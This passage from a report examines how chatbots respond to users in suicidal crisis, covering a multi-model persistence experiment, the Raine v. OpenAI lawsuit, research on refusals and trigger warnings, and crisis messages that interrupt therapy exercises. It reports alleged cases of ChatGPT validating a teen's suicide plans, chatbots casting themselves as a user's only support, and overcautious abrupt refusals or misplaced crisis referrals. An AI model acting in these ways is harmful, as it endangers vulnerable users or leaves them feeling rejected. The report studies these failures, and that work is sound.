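However, this result depends on a fairly subjective label. When four language models coded a sample of the replies, the share they marked as presenting the chatbot as the user's support ranged from 14.5% to 35.0%. The persistence scores are more reliable, since the two models that judged whether a reply contained a referral agreed 98.6% of the time.

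The simulated user was much less responsive than a real one. It had no age or history, and it gave the same list of refusals in every conversation, in a fixed order that hardly depended on what the chatbot had asked. A couple of the refusals hinted at a reason, such as a feeling that nobody would understand. But a chatbot that asked what was stopping the user got the next refusal on the list instead of a real answer, so the experiment can measure how often chatbots ask but not whether asking works.

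The researchers tested all 17 models through a programming interface, without the crisis banners used in consumer apps. Those banners can keep a referral on screen after the model has stopped mentioning it. The results also cover only English conversations with models available in September 2026.

### Raine v. OpenAI

A lawsuit over a teenager's death has made the question of what a chatbot should do after a referral more urgent. Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. As part of its defense, OpenAI claims that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times.

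The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The second figure is hard to interpret because some of those mentions may have been referrals to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. More seriously, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and validated his plans.

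The suit also claims that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put continued use ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025, the family added that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before he died (Ostrovsky, 2025). Futurism reports that the amended complaint points to changes in May 2024 and February 2025 to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and asks for a jury trial.

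OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its filing that Adam had told ChatGPT he had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms.

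Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using the chatbot in just the way it was programmed to work (Carrier Management, 2025).

A court will have to decide who is right about the cause and the company's responsibility. But by OpenAI's account, the conversations about suicide continued despite more than 100 referrals. The number alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT asked him why he hadn't followed the advice, or what else it wrote in the same replies.

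One detail in OpenAI's filing makes the count look weaker as a defense. Claims Journal (2025), which carried a longer version of the Bloomberg report, quotes the company's lawyers as saying Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. His family may well dispute this. If he did write it, another suggestion to talk to someone he trusted would have repeated advice he believed had already failed. A useful reply would have had to help him find a different person or service, or a clearer way to say how much danger he was in.

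In the month of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in longer ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not name Adam or admit that this had happened to him, but its statement explains how a chatbot could make many correct referrals and still become dangerous.

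OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health, but it gives no results.

Outsiders may be able to read more of the transcripts later. OpenAI first submitted them under seal, but wrote in a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The company says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

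The Raine case has not reached trial. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on the coordination request, lists the Raine case. Coordination lets one court handle trial preparation for suits that raise the same questions. Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says these suits concern GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

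MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers by August 2026. None of these steps decides whether the referrals were adequate.

### Repeating the referral, dropping it or staying with the user

Repeating a referral can be sensible because suicidal thoughts can change within an hour, and someone who refuses at ten o'clock may be ready to call at midnight. If a person says they intend to act today and the chatbot accepts the first refusal, they could die, while an unwanted sentence does little harm. The case for repeating is weaker when the chatbot only makes the same offer again. In the ResourceBot study, people saw the same offers repeatedly, and none of them reported using a crisis service within the hour. If the repetition annoys the user into closing the chat,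 the chatbot can no longer recommend anything.

Others would argue for dropping the subject, at least when there is no sign of immediate danger. The user is entitled to refuse, and may be describing suicidal thoughts for the first time. Pressure may also backfire with someone who values their independence. In the study of self-injury described above, people with a greater sense of autonomy were less willing to seek help because they viewed it more negatively. The researchers did not test whether pressure made this worse, so the idea that it would backfire is a guess.

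The main danger of dropping the subject is that the user keeps talking to the chatbot as their only confidant. The Raine family alleges something close to this. Nepal and colleagues think giving up after one refusal is hard to justify, but they write that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

One suggestion is for chatbots to borrow from gatekeeper training, which prepares ordinary people such as teachers to respond to someone who may be suicidal. The well-known Question, Persuade, Refer program teaches people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it. The gatekeeper aims to lead the person to other support rather than become their main support.

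Many people find it hard to ask about suicide. *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*, a national survey of Australian adults, found that those who believed asking might put the idea into someone's head were less inclined to ask, and less likely to have asked when they knew someone in distress. Most of the 17 chatbots, however, asked about safety in their first reply, and chatbots also refer people readily. They don't try to persuade the person to accept help before referring them. That persuasion depends on finding out why the person is unwilling.

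Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wishes she were dead, but declines to call a crisis line. The chatbot could offer to keep talking, and ask whether she is safe tonight and why she doesn't want to call. If she says that she once told her sister and her sister got angry, the chatbot could suggest a text service, where she wouldn't have to explain herself to family, or help her write two lines to a cousin she likes. If she refuses that too, it could drop the subject for a while, keep listening, and raise it again before the conversation ends.

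If the user says at any point that she is about to act, the chatbot should recommend emergency help in every reply, even if she has already refused it, and encourage her to get near another person. It can do this while continuing the conversation. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to this approach in the experiment. It kept urging outside help, asked about safety in nearly every reply and offered to keep talking, but it asked about the user's reasons in only 1.6% of its replies.

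This approach seems better than the other two, but the evidence for it is indirect. Trials of messages that ask about barriers have had mixed results, and none tested a chatbot that could respond to the answers over a long conversation. A chatbot also lacks much of what makes a human gatekeeper useful. A teacher, for example, can walk a student to the counselor's office and look for them the next morning. ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is OpenAI's Trusted Contact.

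Staying with the user also makes the conversation longer, and OpenAI found its safeguards less reliable in longer conversations. A company that trains its chatbot to keep talking after a user refuses a referral therefore has to show that the chatbot is still safe 200 messages later. In Nepal and colleagues' test, the refusals stopped at ten and the conversations then moved on to castles, so even the models that did well have not been shown to stay safe for that long.

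A better test would have simulated users who explain their refusal when asked and sometimes change their minds. It would also have recorded whether the chatbot asked about immediate danger in each reply, suggested a different source of help after learning the reason for the refusal, and later returned to the subject. A company would need a randomized trial with real users to find out which approach gets more people to accept help. Everyone could receive the same first referral, and only the chatbot's response to a refusal could vary. Every version would include emergency advice for anyone in immediate danger.

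## Can a warning hurt the person it is meant to protect?

In interviews, some users have said they felt worse after a chatbot refused to talk or gave them a crisis line number, describing feelings of being ashamed, watched or abandoned. Researchers haven't measured how often this happens or how long it lasts, so there is much stronger evidence that these messages can upset people than that they cause lasting harm.

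### Distress, rejection and trauma

People sometimes use the word "trauma" for anything that upsets a user, but a bad evening and a psychiatric condition are very different.

| Possible harm | What it means | Evidence from chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary distress | Anxiety, anger or sadness that fades within hours or days | Users' memories of refusals, and ratings of written scenarios |
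| Feeling rejected | A sense that the chatbot, or everybody, has turned the person away | Interviews with a few users |
| Trauma in the clinical sense | Lasting symptoms, such as intrusive memories, after a terrible event | None of the studies described here measured it |

Psychiatrists normally diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only in people who have faced actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. A chatbot's refusal isn't an event of that kind, but it could remind someone of one. According to the review *Typology of content warnings and trigger warnings*, "triggering" in the clinical sense means that something sparks a traumatic memory and brings back PTSD symptoms.

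Researchers need to measure distress more than once to tell these harms apart. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes an earlier study in which 123 undergraduates read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest just after reading and had fallen two days later. Students who probably had PTSD were more distressed at every point, most likely because of symptoms they already had. Similarly, a user who is very distressed after seeing a crisis banner may have been just as distressed before it appeared.

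### How refusals feel to users

The most detailed account of refusals comes from Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*. In August 2025 they surveyed 32 US adults who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals, who included therapists, trainees and peer support workers.

Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves received a refusal while seeking support. The researchers' definition of a refusal included any reply that did not engage as the user expected, such as a change of subject, and many of the examples were unrelated to suicide.

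The users and professionals surveyed rated written scenarios from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Refusals averaged 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. The average was 3.49 for effects within the same day and 4.07 for effects over days or longer. People disagreed widely, and the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences. The ratings are opinions about what a refusal would do, so they don't show that refusals hurt at first and become harmless later.

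The interviews are more useful because they show how the hurt happens. Tang and colleagues describe five stages, the first of which comes before the refusal, when the user forms an idea of what the chatbot is for. One man saw ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing about other people's conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry because he thought a friend should talk to him about everything. The professionals worried that chatbots have no settled role, whereas therapists work within boundaries that took decades to establish. Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits early, as a therapist tells new clients when they would have to break confidentiality.

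The second stage is the refusal itself, which often felt worst when the chatbot had misread the user. A man aged 66 or over said that one drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt it was no longer on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. A false alarm can make someone feel watched as well as annoyed. Users suggested that the chatbot first check whether it had understood them.

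At the third stage, the wording of the refusal can add to the hurt. One woman said she felt shame when the chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something, because she felt accused of doing something wrong. The man who considered ChatGPT a friend said, "I felt like I was losing a friend." One professional thought that someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

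The woman who had felt shame still came to prefer an open refusal to a disguised one, in which stock phrases appear inside a reply that seems to continue the conversation, because she at least knew that something she had said had set off the system. She said disguised refusals might seem gentler to new users, but they made it hard to work out what was going on and spoiled the voice she relied on for support. OpenAI routes distressing parts of a conversation to a different model, which could cause the same confusion if the tone changes without explanation.

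The fourth stage is the referral, and people's reactions to it depended partly on their circumstances. The man who had lost his "friend" lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, and later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. The woman who had felt shame didn't want to use 988 again because it had checked her location. She also has a disability, and found suggestions such as taking a walk upsetting. The older man found it infantilizing to be told to see a doctor because he already knew he could.

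The professionals generally supported referrals anyway. They didn't trust a chatbot to judge someone's state of mind, and they thought its unpredictable replies were a greater danger in a crisis than a user's hurt feelings. One admitted that giving only a phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them." The two groups disagreed less than it seems, because the users mostly objected to how the chatbot referred them, while the professionals were defending the decision to refer them at all.

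In the final stage, some users accepted the refusal and others looked elsewhere. One understood that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". Another moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. Switching is a safety problem because the new chatbot may have weaker safeguards and won't have the user's earlier conversation. The professionals pointed out that therapists also upset clients, for example by reporting a suicide risk, but can then work to repair the relationship.

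With six users, all volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these reactions are. People who were unmoved by a refusal, or grateful for it, had less reason to take part. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, have even less direct evidence. They propose the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress that follows when a safety rule suddenly ends an emotional conversation. Their main example is one anonymous social media post. They argue from theories of attachment and therapy that such refusals could make people less willing to seek help in future, but they didn't test this.

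### What trigger warnings do

Researchers have run controlled experiments on trigger warnings, which are notices that upcoming material may bring back bad experiences. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023), Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of 12 studies. They expressed each effect as a standardized difference, *d*:

*d = (average with a warning − average without a warning) ÷ standard deviation*

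The table's estimates come from a January 2022 draft, as summarized by Life in Mind, an Australian suicide prevention website. The numbers of studies come from *Caution*, an Association for Psychological Science article about the published version.

| Outcome | Studies | *d* (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 (0.09 to 0.77) |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.10) |
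| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14) |

If anxiety follows a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average person who saw a warning was more anxious than about 67% of those who didn't. After seeing the material, the two groups were almost equally distressed. The warnings did little to make people avoid the material and, according to the published abstract, increased engagement with it in some circumstances.

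A later diary study also suggests that warnings don't put many people off. It followed 261 people aged 17 to 25 for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning still chose to view the material, and they said they did so out of curiosity, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025).

These results apply best to notices a chatbot places before upsetting content. A line such as "this answer may be distressing" probably won't stop a vulnerable user from reading on, so the chatbot should leave out any dangerous information. The results apply much less well to crisis referrals. A crisis banner usually appears after the user has mentioned suicide, so it isn't warning them about something they are about to read. It also gives them something to do, whereas Bridgland and her colleagues observed that trigger warnings typically tell people they may become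 upset without explaining how to feel better.

The increase in anxiety could matter for notices at the start of a chat that explain what happens if the user mentions suicide. More detailed wording may help. PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* reports a study in which vague warnings seemed to do more harm than detailed ones, although neither reduced distress. But detail also has risks. *Does Trauma-Informed Care Have a Place in Audiology?*, a review about hearing and balance clinics, notes that telling patients they may vomit during a balance test makes vomiting more likely.

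Three suicide prevention researchers write in National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings* that most of the trigger warning studies included trauma survivors, but mainly tested adults in Western countries and measured only immediate reactions. They add that many young people have told them that warnings about self-harm content are helpful. Young people may value having a choice even if the warning doesn't reduce their distress. None of this evidence shows how someone in a suicidal crisis reacts to a chatbot's message.

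### Writing a better reply

In a Partnership on AI primer, Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis may itself harm them, and that a phone number is not a safety plan. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one provider brings the patient directly to the next. The primer cites research in which teenagers with depression or anxiety were more likely to take up care after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral. But a human provider made those introductions, and the AI companies, clinicians and others at Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop considered the problem of making warm handoffs from chatbots largely unsolved.

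The primer also describes five things that a panel of four licensed professionals expected from a reply to someone in crisis: naming the risk, showing concern, encouraging the person to seek help, giving a specific source of help, and inviting them to keep talking. Judd and colleagues used the same list for their experiment with clinicians. Both teams measured whether chatbots met this standard, but neither measured whether users were safer when they did.

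In trauma-informed care, staff assume that any patient may have lived through trauma, so they explain what is happening, avoid blame and offer choices. A chatbot can follow these principles without asking the user what happened to them.

Suppose a woman has spent an hour telling a chatbot about a difficult year, then writes that she doesn't want to be alive anymore. The chatbot might reply abruptly, "I can't discuss this topic. Please call 988 or contact a mental health professional." The number works, so this reply would pass a test that only checks for a referral. But it sounds as if she has broken a rule, and it doesn't ask whether she is in danger. The table shows how to build a better reply. Both replies are invented for this example.

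| Purpose | Wording | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge what she said | "You don't want to be alive right now. That sounds very painful, and I'm glad you told me." | Users' preferences and expert judgment |
| Ask about safety | "Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight?" | Research on people asking people; not tested in this reply |
| Explain the limit without blame | "I'm an AI, so I can't check on you or send help. You haven't done anything wrong by telling me." | Users' comments and expert judgment |
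| Offer specific help and a choice | "You can call or text 988 at any hour, or I can help you write to someone you trust. Which would be easier?" | Mixed results from trials of related messages; this choice is untested |
| Stay present | "You can keep talking to me while you decide." | Expert judgment |

The acknowledgment restates what the user meant, so she can tell that the chatbot has understood. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the highest-ranked reply acknowledged the user before showing crisis resources. The acknowledgment accepts her pain without agreeing that her situation is hopeless, since agreeing would be dangerous, however kind it sounded. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how a therapist might respond to a patient who feels like a burden by taking the feeling seriously, then looking at the evidence for it together.

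The best evidence is on asking people directly about suicide. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study it cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said that talking about suicide wasn't distressing. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* points out that people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless asked. These findings come mostly from conversations with clinicians and researchers, who can act on the answer.

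One question is only a start. *Predicting short-term suicide risk* advises clinicians to explore suicidal thoughts gradually rather than run through a yes-or-no questionnaire, and to cover how often the thoughts come and whether the person feels out of control. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) found little evidence on how professionals word their questions, so they studied recordings of real appointments. If the woman says she is about to act, emergency help comes first.

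The sentence about limits follows a suggestion from Tang and colleagues' interviews. The woman who had felt shame preferred Replika's way of declining, which was to apologize and say it was still learning to talk about the subject. The wording has to be honest, so the chatbot shouldn't suggest that everything will stay private if the company may read the conversation or alert a relative. Mentioning that it is an AI could upset some lonely users, but here it explains why she needs another person.

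Offering a choice gives the user back some control. A professional in the same study suggested asking users which of two crisis services they would be more likely to contact, because choosing reminds people that they can still act. The options have to suit the person. For someone who self-injures without wanting to die, one option could be a coping skill such as paced breathing. Dialectical behavior therapy, one of the best-supported treatments for self-injury, teaches this skill.

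Ni and Yang propose a similar but much longer process of ten steps, which starts with explaining the chatbot's safety rules before any crisis. Many of the steps are sensible, such as offering two to four options and checking that the plan suits the user. But their checklist has no sample line for asking whether the user is thinking about suicide, though it has one for asking how it feels to hear about the chatbot's rules. Someone in danger may not have the patience for ten steps. The reply in the table is about 80 words long, and nobody has tested whether it works better than the abrupt one.

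### When a warm reply becomes a substitute for help

A kind reply could give a lonely user less reason to call anyone, especially if the chatbot presents itself as her support, as some did in the experiment by Nepal and colleagues. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists that rated chatbots an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers seeking mental health support. The assessors warned that an empathetic tone can feel helpful while delaying human help.

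Companies may also profit when users stay. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that a safer ChatGPT would be less flattering and less engaging, and therefore less profitable. Some well-meant proposals could also encourage users to stay. Ni and Yang's last step invites the user to come back so that they can "keep building on what's working for you". This would be reassuring from a therapist with an appointment next week, but from a chatbot it could encourage the user to rely on it even more. One professional in Tang and colleagues' study suggested that a chatbot could ask users whom they had called, because they wouldn't want to disappoint it. This might get users to call someone, but it depends on the attachment to chatbots that worries critics.

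Being abrupt is a poor way to prevent dependence, since a user who feels rejected can open another chatbot. It is better for the chatbot to stay warm and use that warmth to help the user reach other people. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, calls for this kind of warm handoff to crisis services. In the invented reply, the chatbot offers to keep talking only while the woman decides whom to contact.

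Training a chatbot to do this reliably will be difficult. Partnership on AI still lists among the main challenges how to validate people's feelings without flattering them and how to hand over users who don't want to talk to a human.

### Crisis messages during therapy exercises

A referral can also come at the wrong moment. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that safety training leads chatbots to disrupt therapy. They tested four models on 250 synthetic excerpts from prolonged exposure therapy, a treatment for PTSD. The patient describes a traumatic memory in detail, and the therapist helps them stay with it so that they learn they can bear the distress. Interrupting to comfort the patient can prevent this learning.

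The models often interrupted. When one patient was recalling a car crash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to notice their feet on the floor and mentioned a crisis line. Three other AI models, acting as judges, flagged 274 cases in which a model had brought up crisis lines or emergency services inappropriately. Gemini accounted for 139 of these, Qwen 3.5 for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a current emergency.

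This last mistake could easily happen outside therapy. A user who describes an assault from years ago may feel unheard if the chatbot tells them to call the police immediately. Asking whether they are in danger now would usually show whether they need that referral, which is another reason to ask first.

The evidence for actual harm is much weaker than the title suggests. No patients took part, and no clinicians checked the judges' ratings. The judges agreed poorly on whether a reply was therapeutically appropriate (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). The steep fall in scores at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm is based on only six of the 250 excerpts. Suhas BN and colleagues also give two scores for Sonnet's appropriateness in those six excerpts, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another.

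In their second experiment, the models had to guide people through an exercise from cognitive behavioral therapy, which involved challenging unhelpful thoughts about everyday matters such as housework. In 29 cases, the researchers added a statement of distress, such as having thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet often acknowledged the statement, completed the exercise and then asked about safety. The researchers counted this as interference, and Sonnet's score for avoiding interference fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Gemini and Qwen scored 0.99 or more because they hardly ever added anything about safety.

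Sonnet's reply was arguably better by the standards of suicide prevention. A person who mentions thoughts of self-harm while talking about housework may hope someone will ask about them. A check at the end of the exercise has little downside, and saying nothing could leave a real danger unnoticed.

The two experiments also make it harder to blame the interruptions on safety training in general. Sonnet almost never brought up crisis lines inappropriately in the trauma exercises but added the most safety checks in the other experiment, while Gemini and Qwen did the reverse. The researchers didn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training, so they can't show that it caused the interruptions. The results support a narrower rule for companies that build therapy tools, which is that a clinician should decide in advance which exercises a crisis message may interrupt, and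 the chatbot should still ask about any new mention of suicide or self-harm.
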